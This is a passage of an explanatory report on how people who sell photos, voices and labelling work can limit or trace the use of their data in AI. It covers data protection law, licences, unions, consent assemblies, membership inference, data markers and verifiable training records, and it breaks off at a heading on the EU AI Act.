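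The Board gave a model adapted to imitate a particular person's voice as an example of one that is not anonymous. If the GDPR had covered the actors who sued Lovo, they would therefore have kept their data protection rights over their voice clones. Someone who was one of thousands of readers in a speech dataset might not keep those rights, because the finished model may contain nothing that anyone could link to them.

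In the selfie example, the platform's first client could train a face-matching model, show that nobody can recover the contributors' faces from it, and sell the model to the surveillance company. The GDPR would no longer apply to the sale, so no compatibility test would be required. According to the Board, the GDPR does not apply to later use of a truly anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Regulators could still punish the training, and the Board mentions deletion of the model as a possible measure, but regulators would have to act against the developer before the model spread.

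### A purpose for the model itself

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model. In its example, a university hospital trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from speech recordings that psychiatric patients volunteer to improve treatment. Because the hospital anonymises everything, it may give the model to an insurance company, which could run it on calls to its telephone hotline. The hospital could also pass on the anonymised recordings and let the insurer train its own model.

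Under the first of two proposed rules, a developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. This would stop a hospital from passing a model to an insurer for a different purpose. Under the second rule, which covers datasets, anyone who trains a model would have to prove why the data was originally collected and keep to that purpose, even if the data is anonymous. Developers of models with high-risk secondary uses would also have to register with a public authority.

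The proposal would protect people whom the patients' consent cannot protect, such as insurance applicants. The GDPR already covers an insurer that scores a particular applicant, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that applicants often have to agree to this or go without insurance. A rule on the model would apply regardless of what the applicant signed.

Critics have long argued that purpose limitation conflicts with data analysis, whose value lies in unexpected findings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would encourage research, because patients will share data more readily if the results cannot end up with an insurer. This is plausible for psychiatric patients but does not fully answer the objection. If a hospital discovered that its model also detects early Parkinson's disease, it would have to ask whether "psychiatric care" covers that use, and a strict reading would hurt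 patients. On their project website, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give a version of the dataset rule that requires only compatible purposes, which would leave room for the Parkinson's test.

Critics also object that nobody can name every purpose when designing a system. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) defends the duty to disclose purposes against this objection, partly because not every AI system creates enough value to justify the data it uses. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) argues that data-driven systems could technically work with far less data than they use. Neither argument applies well to a general chatbot, which a developer builds to have many uses. Under this duty, its developer would either declare a purpose so wide that it excludes nothing or stop building general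 models.

Proving why data was collected would also be difficult. Researchers kept using faces from withdrawn datasets because copies no longer recorded their origin, and a buyer of such a copy could not show the data's original purpose. The proposal would therefore ban training on data of unknown purpose, which would affect small research groups as well as surveillance companies. It looks most workable where a model has a narrow task and its contributors received a clear promise, as with the hospital or the face login project.

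### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws at once, including the GDPR. The changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments sit, before they can take effect. Several would affect contributors:

- Information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, which would write part of the Deloitte ruling into the law and give buyers of coded data a clearer exit.
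- Later use for scientific research would count as compatible without any reference to the five factors, and a new definition would make clear that research may serve commercial interests.
- Companies could rely on their legitimate interests to develop AI with personal data, subject to a right to object.
- Companies could refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

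The last change could matter a great deal to workers. The African moderators used the right of access to obtain their contracts, and an employer might argue that this served a purpose other than data protection. In February 2026 the Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they thought went further than the Court had.

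### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The strictest American rule for faces and voices is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The voice actors and journalists suing nine technology companies rely on this law. A private company that collects voiceprints or face scans must tell people in writing why and for how long, and must get a written release. It must destroy the data when the purpose is complete or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

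The Illinois act also forbids companies to sell biometric identifiers, even with consent. It counts face scans as biometric identifiers, but not photographs. A platform that sells selfies can therefore argue that it sells only photographs, and that the developer who scans them must get the release.

Illinois's biometric privacy act also offers less protection when companies handle the data mainly outside the state. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading a dataset of faces that IBM had compiled from online photographs, including theirs. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ended both cases because the companies' relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

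The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can seek the deletion of models built with people's data. Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, this was untrue for most users, and the company also used faces from users' photos to build recognition software that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

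An order like this makes misuse expensive, and the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a model contains personal data. But the FTC's case rested largely on promises that Everalbum had broken. A platform that says only that it will use contributors' selfies "to develop AI" is much harder to accuse of deception, so this approach can reward vague promises.

### The Philippines and India

Many contributors live in countries whose laws resemble the GDPR. The Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012, for example, allows later processing only for purposes compatible with the declared ones. It also gives people the right to know the names and addresses of recipients and the reasons for the disclosure, which Europeans could not be sure of until 2023. The act can apply abroad when the data concerns a Philippine citizen or resident and the company has certain links with the country. It excludes data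 that was lawfully collected from foreigners abroad and is only processed in the Philippines. This exclusion suits the outsourcing industry and does not affect selfies that Filipinos contribute.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 limits consent to a specified purpose and the data necessary for it. People may ask which companies have received their data. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the act.

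The act applies to companies abroad that process data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign platform that buys video from people in Chennai could argue that it offers them money, not goods or services, so the act does not cover it. If a local company such as Objectways collects the video, the act applies to that company, and the contributor could ask it who received the footage.

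### Military and security clients

The GDPR does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of individual EU countries. A private platform that collects selfies in Germany must still follow the GDPR when it sells them to an army, but governments may pass laws that restrict the right of access for reasons of defence or security. A contributor may therefore be unable to find out that an army bought their selfies. India's act lets the government exempt entire state agencies on similar grounds.

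Ismail's work for Appen ended in 2018, the year before Kenya passed its Data Protection Act. If he did the same work now for a company in Kenya, he could ask for the personal data it held about him. The Somali telephone calls he transcribed are also personal data, but they are about the speakers, who could ask for them only if they knew about the recordings.

### The five causes under data protection law

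The law helps contributors most when a client withholds the end use. A European platform must state its purpose when contributors upload their data, and it must name the recipients if they ask. But the client's name may reveal little about its product, and the complaints against Scale suggest that some contributors who ask may wait a long time for an answer.

A platform that does not know how data will be used has a legal reason to find out, because it cannot truthfully declare a purpose it has never asked about. It may instead declare a broad purpose without asking, and whether that is lawful depends largely on whether regulators accept "AI development" as a specified purpose. Regulators' strictness also matters when data is collected before anyone has decided on a use, since a strict regulator would treat such stockpiling as unlawful and a lenient one would allow almost all of it.

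When personal data is resold, the compatibility test and the buyer's duty to contact the people in the data protect contributors well, as long as the buyer receives something that identifies them. These protections mostly stop working when the data is used to train a model, because a company that buys an anonymous model does not receive anyone's personal data. A contributor who asks the platform for buyers' names will learn who bought their selfies, but has no right to learn who bought an anonymous model trained on them.

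## Opt-outs, licences and collective control

Data protection rights mostly help contributors individually, after their data has been sold. Contributors could also set limits themselves by refusing certain work in advance, licensing their data on conditions, keeping a right to take it back, or bargaining as a group. These limits work only if somebody can detect a breach and has the power to act on it.

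### A checkbox for weapons and surveillance

Krystal Kauffman, who stopped labelling satellite images when the target became border crossings, wants platforms to add an opt-out for weapons and surveillance projects. Platforms already have much of what this would require. Applicants answer questions about their age, their devices, the music they like and where they shop. The platform turns the answers into qualifications and shows each task only to people who have the right ones. Kauffman asks why a platform that can exclude her for not owning an iPhone cannot let her opt out of work she finds objectionable.

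The platform knows which workers own an iPhone because it asked them. To hide surveillance tasks from workers who opt out, it would also have to ask clients what their tasks are for. Platforms already sort some tasks by content. According to Rojas in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Scale AI says it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task. But a platform can recognise a violent picture by looking at it, while only the client knows why it wants a box drawn around a pedestrian.

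The platform must then decide what to do with tasks whose use it does not know. Suppose it lists 100 tasks, five of which serve surveillance, and clients declare the use of 40, including one of the surveillance tasks.

| Setting for undeclared tasks | Tasks the worker still sees | Surveillance tasks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Show them | 99 | 4 |
| Hide them | 39 | 0 |

The first setting barely protects the worker, and the second makes them miss 56 harmless tasks. Still, if many people chose the second, clients with harmless products would have a reason to declare them, because undeclared tasks would take longer to fill. Clients with something to hide could lie. The platform could make the declaration a term of the client's contract and sue over a false one, though it may hesitate to sue a client that brings in a large part of its revenue.

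Kauffman's box was only a proposal when she published it in February 2026, and nobody has yet had to enforce it. If a platform offered the box and ignored it, a contributor would have a claim against the platform. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Everalbum, which ran face recognition on people who had not turned it on, shows that a regulator can also punish a company for ignoring people's choices.

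Workers also have to be able to afford to opt out. At Appen's centre in the Philippines, content moderators may ask for a transfer, but many workers feel they have little real choice about assignments, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers. When a project ends, Appen puts its workers on unpaid leave until another one has room for them. A worker who had opted out of some projects could wait longer.

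### Licences that restrict use

A licence can restrict people the contributor never deals with. Responsible-AI licences, first proposed in 2018, let anyone use a dataset or model except for a list of banned purposes. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion released it in 2022 under a licence of this kind, which forbids harassment and some uses in law enforcement and immigration. Anyone who adapts the model and shares the result must pass on the same restrictions.

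Such a licence can bind people through contract or copyright. A contract binds only people who accept its terms, whereas copyright also covers a stranger who gets a copy elsewhere. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software, a US federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a public licence can infringe copyright. But this helps only if the user needed the copyright owner's permission, and courts have not settled whether training on a recording requires it. On most platforms the contributor has also signed the copyright away, so the platform would have to sue.

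Use restrictions on Stable Diffusion have not prevented misuse. Hawkins and colleagues found downloadable models that depict real women and often seem intended for sexual images, many of them built from versions of Stable Diffusion. The models' makers are numerous and mostly anonymous, and no well-known lawsuit has enforced the restrictions against them. Removal by the hosting site has been more practical, but Civitai's ban only moved thousands of the models to another site.

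Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has kept tighter control of its archive, which holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech recorded over more than 30 years. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the speakers keep ownership of their contributions, and the licence forbids using Te Hiku's tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking. Te Hiku calls it a *kaitiakitanga* licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. The terms for software that connects to its tools also forbid using them to build a separate collection of Māori-language data.

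Te Hiku's control comes more from training the models itself than from the licence. It does not have to rely on an outside developer to use the recordings as agreed, and it can cut off customers who break the rules. Speakers also know which organisation they are trusting. But Te Hiku cannot stop anyone from gathering Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on recordings from the web, has transcribed Māori since 2022. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation roll out a speech model.

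The Nwulite Obodo licence for African language data sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. Its designers, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, object that standard open licences treat a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational as equals, although only the multinational has the computers and money to build a product quickly. Under the terms set out by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, users in developing countries may use, change and share the data freely, provided they share it under the same licence and keep it within developing countries. Users elsewhere owe royalties or other benefits to the datasets' creators.

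The licence determines who pays but puts almost no limits on how the data is used. A developing country's police force could train a speech recogniser on the data for free, and a foreign army could do so if it paid. The duty to respect the rights of local communities might exclude some of these uses, but somebody would have to argue that in court. In *NOODL*, an analysis commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) calls the licence an experiment and reports that only one dataset uses it so far. That dataset's licensors would have to enforce the licence themselves, probably against a foreign company with far more money for lawyers.

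### Common Voice and the Data Collective

Mozilla released Common Voice, its collection of volunteers' recordings, under CC0, a legal tool that gives up copyright as completely as the law allows. Downloaders promise not to try to identify the speakers, but they may use the recordings for anything, so a military contractor can train a model on the Swahili recordings under the same terms as a student.

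There are good reasons not to restrict how the recordings are used. A student can start work without asking anyone, and researchers can combine the recordings with other data without checking whether the licences conflict. Restrictions can also favour large companies, which have staff to read and negotiate licences. But without restrictions, volunteers who would happily help a student have no way to exclude a contractor.

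Mozilla has since started the Data Collective, where organisations can share datasets while keeping ownership and control. Tarkowski describes the idea behind it as deliberate "friction". An open licence gives everyone permission in advance, whereas an owner who makes people apply can learn who wants the data and why, and can refuse. Hugging Face similarly lets dataset owners approve requests.

An owner who approves each request can enforce conditions before anyone breaks them, which is much easier than finding and suing a user afterwards. But an applicant can give a misleading purpose, as the ABCD Study's scientists say Bryan Pesta did. Requiring approval also comes too late for recordings that Mozilla has already released, because nobody can withdraw a CC0 dedication. The dataset's owner usually decides who gets access, so volunteers benefit only if the owner shares their objections or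 lets them take part in the decision.

### What Sony promised the people in its face dataset

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is one of the most careful attempts to give contributors a say. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to check whether software that finds or recognises people works equally well for everyone.

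Sony required its data suppliers to include certain information in their invitations to recruits, including the project's goal, the pay, the fact that the pictures would be public, and the risk that someone might use them for deepfakes, fake profiles, or commercial or political purposes (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The consent form named Sony as the client. Everyone in the pictures had to be an adult and pass a short English test, though one sample question, on the meaning of "significant", tests vocabulary rather than understanding of the risks.

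The median pay was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, according to Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Contributors can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep the money. Sony handles a withdrawal in these steps:

1. The contributor writes to Sony, which checks their identity and has 30 days to act.
2. Sony removes the pictures and the labels attached to them, and tries to replace them with pictures of a similar person.
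3. It publishes a new version of the dataset.
4. It emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it.

Sony can do the last step because people must give a name, an organisation, an email address and an intended use before downloading the pictures. They also agree to terms that forbid redistribution, the practice that kept withdrawn face datasets in use. But Sony does not track what users do with the files, so it would probably not notice if someone ignored the email. It could sue a user who broke the terms, and a contributor could complain to a regulator or sue Sony. Both accounts date from around the release, too early to report how any withdrawal went.

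Contributors to FHIBE had to accept that withdrawing their pictures does not affect software already developed with them. This matters less than it would for most datasets, because users may use FHIBE only to test systems or to train methods that detect or reduce bias. Testing does not change a model's parameters, so deleting the pictures removes almost everything. A right to withdraw would protect people much less if a company had bought their selfies for training. Sony also forbids using FHIBE to test software for law enforcement, emotion recognition or the detection of suspicious behaviour.

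Sony spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 pictures, of which it kept about a third, and around $450,000 more on checks, lawyers and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each published picture, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At the $10.75 Sony paid for each picture it collected, Clickworker's order of 300,000 photographs would have cost about $3.2 million, which a large company could afford but a university department could not. Even large companies would struggle to pay such prices for hundreds of millions of images.

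Paying contributors did not guarantee their consent either. Xiang and colleagues rejected 5,855 pictures, a fifth of the total, over problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because the sender might not be the person shown. They then searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found pictures of 14 online. If the others were similar, the dataset may still include more than 50 people whose pictures somebody else could have copied from the web, though some of them may have sent in their own published pictures. The researchers suspect that good pay attracted fraud.

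Two choices also limit what the example proves. Sony did not accept residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, perhaps because some of these states have strict biometric laws. This excluded some of the people with the strongest legal claims. Two of the face-matching systems it tested were also trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset Microsoft withdrew in 2019. FHIBE is meant for testing existing systems for bias, but their training data shows how much of the field still relies on faces collected without permission.

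### Workers' associations and unions

A single contributor who refuses a task is easy to replace, so some have organised. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has about 800 members. In 2025 it was preparing a code of conduct for the big labelling platforms. Rojas says the code covers employment contracts with fair pay, freedom of association, breaks and psychological support. None of these demands concerns how the data will be used. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, has raised that subject elsewhere, but members who have not received their wages have more urgent complaints.

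Platforms could ignore the code, since Kenya has no law on annotation work. The association was considering legal action against Remotasks, which closed many Kenyan accounts in March 2024, allegedly without paying what it owed. Remotasks' parent company says that the workers had broken its rules and that it paid for all completed work. American workers have little protection either. GlobalLogic, which helped to train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several complained about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic would not comment, and the timing alone does not prove that the complaints led to the dismissals.

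Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk can put pressure on clients without a contract by rating them on a website called Turkopticon. In a 2014 experiment, clients with good ratings attracted workers nearly twice as fast as clients with bad ones, according to *Operating an employer reputation system*. Reviewers could use such a site to warn others about a client's military contracts, but they would need to know the client's name, which Mechanical Turk shows and Appen often does not. The site would also rely on a few people to do much of the reviewing. On Turkopticon, most reviewers wrote one review in a typical month, while a dozen or so wrote more than 50.

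Unions can negotiate much more control through contracts. The agreement that ended the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, generally requires film and television studios to get a performer's consent before using their digital replica in a new way, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Under the union's 2025 agreement with video game companies, performers can also suspend, during a strike, their consent to new material made with their replicas.

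The union can take a studio that breaks the agreement to arbitration, so an actor does not have to sue alone. In May 2025 it also filed a charge with the federal labour board against a subsidiary of Epic Games over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had approved the voice, but the union complained that the company had replaced actors' work without bargaining.

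These agreements protect people whose faces and voices have commercial value, who work for a known list of employers and who can stop production by striking. Simon Lee, whose avatar posed as a doctor, would have benefited from being able to approve each use. A refugee transcribing Somali has none of these advantages. Platforms generally treat such workers as independent contractors, who have weaker rights to bargain collectively in many countries.

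### Consent assemblies

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose consent assemblies in *From Clicks to Consensus*. Each assembly would be a panel of randomly chosen people who resemble the wider group in age, income, education and so on. They would hear from the company and its critics, discuss the plan, and decide on the group's behalf whether to consent and on what conditions. The model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland used before its votes on same-sex marriage and abortion.

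The researchers imagined how assemblies might replace cookie notices and approve the training of generative AI, but they did not run one. The idea is attractive for paid data because the panel can meet when somebody proposes a use. If a platform had sold 4,000 people's selfies for face login and then received an offer from a maker of street cameras, a panel of 40 contributors could question the buyer, sign a non-disclosure agreement if necessary, and refuse the offer. A biobank's access committee does something similar.

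An assembly would still overrule some people. If a tenth of the contributors objected to street cameras, an assembly of 40 would include about four of them, who would lose a majority vote. All objectors would need a right to withdraw their pictures before the sale. EU law treats consent to the use of personal data as an individual's decision, so an assembly could add a safeguard but could not consent on contributors' behalf.

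Who sits on the panel matters just as much. Contributors in Pakistan may see nothing wrong with cameras in Moscow. Kyi and colleagues want the panel to represent the people whom the data processing affects, which could include Moscow's residents. Julia Scherbakova's neighbours would then have a say, which a contributor's signature cannot give them. A platform that promised to obey its panel could be sued for breaking the promise, but without a law or a contract the panel could only advise.

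### What Fairwork scores

Fairwork, run from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Centre, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It gave Appen a four after assessing its centre in the Philippines using documents, a site visit, 14 interviews and a survey of 129 workers, about 9 per cent of the workforce.

A company can earn all ten points in this scheme without telling workers who the client is or what the product will do. It must warn workers of a job's risks before they accept it, but the scheme's example of a risk is violent content. It must identify the party that employs the worker, which for Appen's workers is Appen, not its client. It must also tell workers what data it collects about them, but not what it does with their labels. Its workers could therefore help a military agency without knowing it.

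Fairwork has no legal power over a company and needs its cooperation to assess it this thoroughly. Even so, Appen made 15 changes during its assessment, including dropping a program that tracked remote workers and deleting a clause about collecting data on trade union membership. These changes suggest that a company will give up some practices when someone examines it closely and publishes a score.

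Fairwork could add a requirement that workers be told the category of end use before they accept a project. Its certification scheme encourages companies at the top of supply chains to write its standards into supplier contracts, so the requirement would put pressure on clients, who know the most about the end use. But the Appen assessment covered about 1,400 employees in one building, and most of the company's million or so contributors work remotely, as Ismail did.

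### Which causes each method addresses

| Method | Causes it can reduce | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out checkbox | Client withholds the use; platform does not know it | Clients declare the use truthfully |
| Licence that restricts use | Resale; nobody has decided the use | The owner finds and pursues violations |
| Right to withdraw | Resale; nobody has decided the use | Contributors hear of the new use before training |
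| Union agreement on replicas | Client withholds the use; nobody has decided it | Performers work under the agreement |
| Consent assembly | Resale; nobody has decided the use | The seller must obey the decision |
| Fairwork assessment | None at present | Fairwork starts scoring disclosure |

An opt-out checkbox would do little about resale, because a platform can hide a task only while the work is on offer. Adding a licence would cover more, because it could pass the contributor's refusal on to later buyers. Withdrawal rights also need a promise to notify contributors of new uses, as the American brain study showed.

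None of these methods lets contributors trace their data into a trained model. Sony largely avoided the problem by forbidding training, and Te Hiku by training its own models. Anyone who sells data to an outside developer needs another way to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

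## Tracing data into models, and the laws that require it

A bank that buys a speech recogniser may want to trace its training data back from the model to the datasets, the platforms that supplied them and the terms contributors accepted. Someone who sold a recorded phone call and wants to know where it went must trace that one file forwards through every resale, into products they may never have heard of.

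A bank buying a model can ask what data went into it, and can refuse to pay until the developer looks up the answer. Nobody can look up which models used a contributor's data, because that information is scattered among companies that do not report to each other. Most provenance rules require something like an ingredients list, which may tell a shopper that a chocolate bar contains cocoa from Ghana but doesn't tell a farmer in Ghana which bars contain their cocoa.

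### Records attached to the data

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for signed records inside media files. A camera or editing program logs what it did to a picture, calculates a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and signs both. Anyone who receives the picture can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. An optional entry can record that the owner does not allow AI training.

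A screenshot usually doesn't keep a picture's provenance record, and most pictures never had one, so a missing record proves nothing. The signature on a record shows who made a statement, but not that it is true, so a platform could sign a false claim about consent. The record also doesn't carry over into a trained model, because the model keeps parameters, not files.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Mastercard, has published standards for describing whole datasets. The supplier fills in fields such as the source, the licence, the intended use and the location of any consent documents. Buyers can then compare datasets or reject those with blank fields. The form contains only what the supplier chooses to enter, and none of that information goes back to the contributor.

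Such records also become incomplete and inaccurate when people repackage data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use to adjust language models. Legal and AI experts traced each dataset to its origin and compared its licence with the one shown on popular download sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong, often too permissive. A contributor's restriction, such as "no military use", could be lost or misstated in the same way.

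### Guessing from the model's behaviour

When the records are missing, a contributor may have only the finished model to examine. Models usually make slightly smaller errors on examples they trained on than on similar new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to guess whether an item was in the training set. The tester computes a score from the model's error on the item and treats any score beyond a chosen threshold as a sign that the model trained on it.

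Most tests of this method compare old documents with new ones, so they may only detect the documents' age. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose makers publish its training data and the order in which it was used. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated a late stage of the training, changing almost nothing else. The official model, trained without the inserted documents, served as the baseline.

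The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the model had never seen either document and saw the inserted one once. In 85 per cent of these pairs, the inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's. Training therefore leaves a trace, but a small one compared with the ordinary differences between documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, the test identified 3.8 per cent of used ones. A refined version identified 8.8 per cent. Both versions relied on the official model for comparison, which no outsider investigating a commercial product would have. Tests that used only the finished model identified at most 1.6 per cent, barely better than picking at random.

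If a contributor could run the 3.8 per cent test on one selfie and the result was positive, the probability that the developer had used the selfie would depend on how likely that was before the test. The table applies the test to 100,000 selfies in three situations.

| Share of selfies the developer used | Used selfies flagged | Unused selfies flagged | Chance that a flagged selfie was used |
|---|---|---|---|
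| 0.2 per cent | 8 | 998 | 0.8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 190 | 950 | 17 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1,900 | 500 | 79 per cent |

A contributor who has no particular reason to suspect a developer is in the first row, where more than 99 out of 100 alarms are false. A contributor in the last row already has good evidence, and would probably get no alarm even if their selfie had been used, since the test misses 96 per cent of used selfies. A negative result would reduce the chance that it was used only from 50 to 49 per cent.

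These rates come from text, and other models may leak more or less. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes the weakness of single-image tests on large models that interpret pictures to how the models are trained. Developers use huge collections and often show the models each image only once, so the models memorise little. Repetition makes detection easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers eight times, the test caught about 79 per cent of them, though on only about 100 pairs. Developers of face recognition often show a model each photograph many times, so their models may be easier to test. But the tester needs the model's detailed scores, and a company that sells street cameras has no reason to provide them.

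### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from many items can add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Their calculation assumes a close comparison model and similar documents that the developer certainly did not use.

The results for audio are less encouraging. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems that generate sound or music. For a model trained on 46,000 clips, 20 clips were enough to show that the developer had used the collection they came from. The other three models had trained on more data, and the test needed 300 clips for two of them and 900 for the third. At ten seconds a clip, 900 clips last two and a half hours. The average LibriVox reader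 in the collection Microsoft used for VALL-E recorded more than three times that much, so they might have enough material if the result holds for speech. A person who sold 24 selfies probably would not have enough, but thousands of contributors to the same order could pool theirs.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) questions whether such results could convince a court. To show that a model's behaviour is suspicious, the accuser must know how the model would have behaved without the disputed data. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to find out, so they cannot say how often their test gives a false positive. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This shift was almost twice as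 large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. A reader's recordings could likewise test positive, even if the developer never used them, because the model had learned from similar voices.

Contributors could avoid much of this problem by deciding at random what to sell. Someone with 400 recordings could toss a coin for each, sell about half and keep the rest private. If a model was not trained on the sold recordings, it should perform no better on them than on the private ones, whatever else it was trained on. But the contributor gives up about half the fee to protect against a use that may never happen.

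### Planting a marker

Zhang and colleagues propose a less demanding test that also uses chance. The owner of a text adds a random number to it before release and later checks how familiar that number is to the model compared with others that could have been chosen. If the model did not train on the text, the number has at most a 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, chance of ranking among the ten most familiar out of 1,000. In general the chance is at most *k/N*, where *k* is the worst rank that counts as a detection and *N* is the number of possibilities. The calculation requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data, but the test works only if the number survives until training, and software that cleans text may well remove it. Zhang and colleagues also accept as proof long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

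For pictures and sound, a marker can be a faint pattern that a model learns and then repeats in its own output. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HMARK* by training an existing face generator further on marked pictures of faces, then running a detector on the new faces it produced. The detector distinguished these faces from those of a generator without the extra training about 98.6 per cent of the time. A thousand marked pictures were enough. When the generator was trained on the same pictures without markers, the detector wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the results. A tester could reduce the effect of such errors by checking many faces from the same generator.

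The test suited the marker because every picture in the additional training carried it. One contributor's 24 selfies among 300,000 would probably leave no detectable pattern. The marker can also slightly alter a person's apparent age or make-up, which might make the picture useless to a client studying how faces age. And the method needs a model that generates pictures. A face-matching model only scores how alike two faces are, so the detector would have nothing to examine.

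The method suits voice cloning better. *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its marker remains detectable after developers adapt a speech generator to marked recordings. The paper tested three systems, including the voice cloner YourTTS. An actor such as Paul Lehrman could mark recordings before delivering them, although anyone who heard the "Kyle Snow" voice could already recognise him. Markers would be more useful to people with less distinctive voices.

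Both methods can hide a short code as well as a simple mark. A platform that sells the same collection to ten buyers could put a different code in each copy. If a code later turned up in the output of an unexpected model, the platform would know which buyer had passed on the data. That would give Clickworker a way to enforce its ban on resale without waiting for a contributor to recognize their own face. The codes would not help with unmarked recordings that contributors had uploaded elsewhere.

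### Commitments that an auditor can check

Markers and membership tests are ways to get information from a developer who may not want to give it. A developer who wants to be believed can provide much stronger evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker of which data produced a model.

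Such procedures generally rely on a commitment, in which the developer publishes hashes of its training data. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the data but prevent the developer from swapping files later unnoticed. In the scheme of *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), an auditor can then send a question about the data, and the developer returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof guarantees mathematically that the answer was computed correctly, and it reveals nothing else.

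Proving every step of training this way takes too long for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network that is small by current standards. At that speed, the 23,852-step stage of OLMo's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated would take about eight months to prove. The paper's own method takes less than a minute for the main calculations of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is faster because it proves how well the finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses, not what the model trained on. A contributor could use it to get a trustworthy measurement of the model's error on one document, but that measurement would only be the input to a weak membership test.

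Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a small risk of undetected cheating in return for speed. Their system works in these steps:

1. Before each update, software records a fingerprint of the model's parameters and of the examples it is about to use.
2. After the update, it records the new parameters and signs the entry. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can quietly delete one.
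3. The software repeats a random sample of updates, about 1 per cent, and checks that the recorded examples really produce the recorded change.
4. Anyone who has an item can later ask whether the developer used it or left it out.

In a test with a two-billion-parameter model, this made training at most 1.19 times slower. Because the software repeats only a sample of updates, it catches large deceptions much more reliably than small ones. If a developer hides data in one update, the software has about a 1 per cent chance of repeating it. If the developer hides data in 100 updates, the software has a 63 per cent chance of repeating at least one. A developer could therefore probably hide one selfie but not a whole collection.

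The system also has gaps that matter to contributors. A developer may keep some data undeclared and reveal only that such data exists, and a contributor's photographs could be in that part. A resized photograph has a different hash from the original, so the contributor's copy might not match anything in the record unless the developer also kept the original's hash. The largest leading models are many times bigger than those in the test. The most important gap is that the developer must choose to run the software.

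### What the EU's AI Act requires

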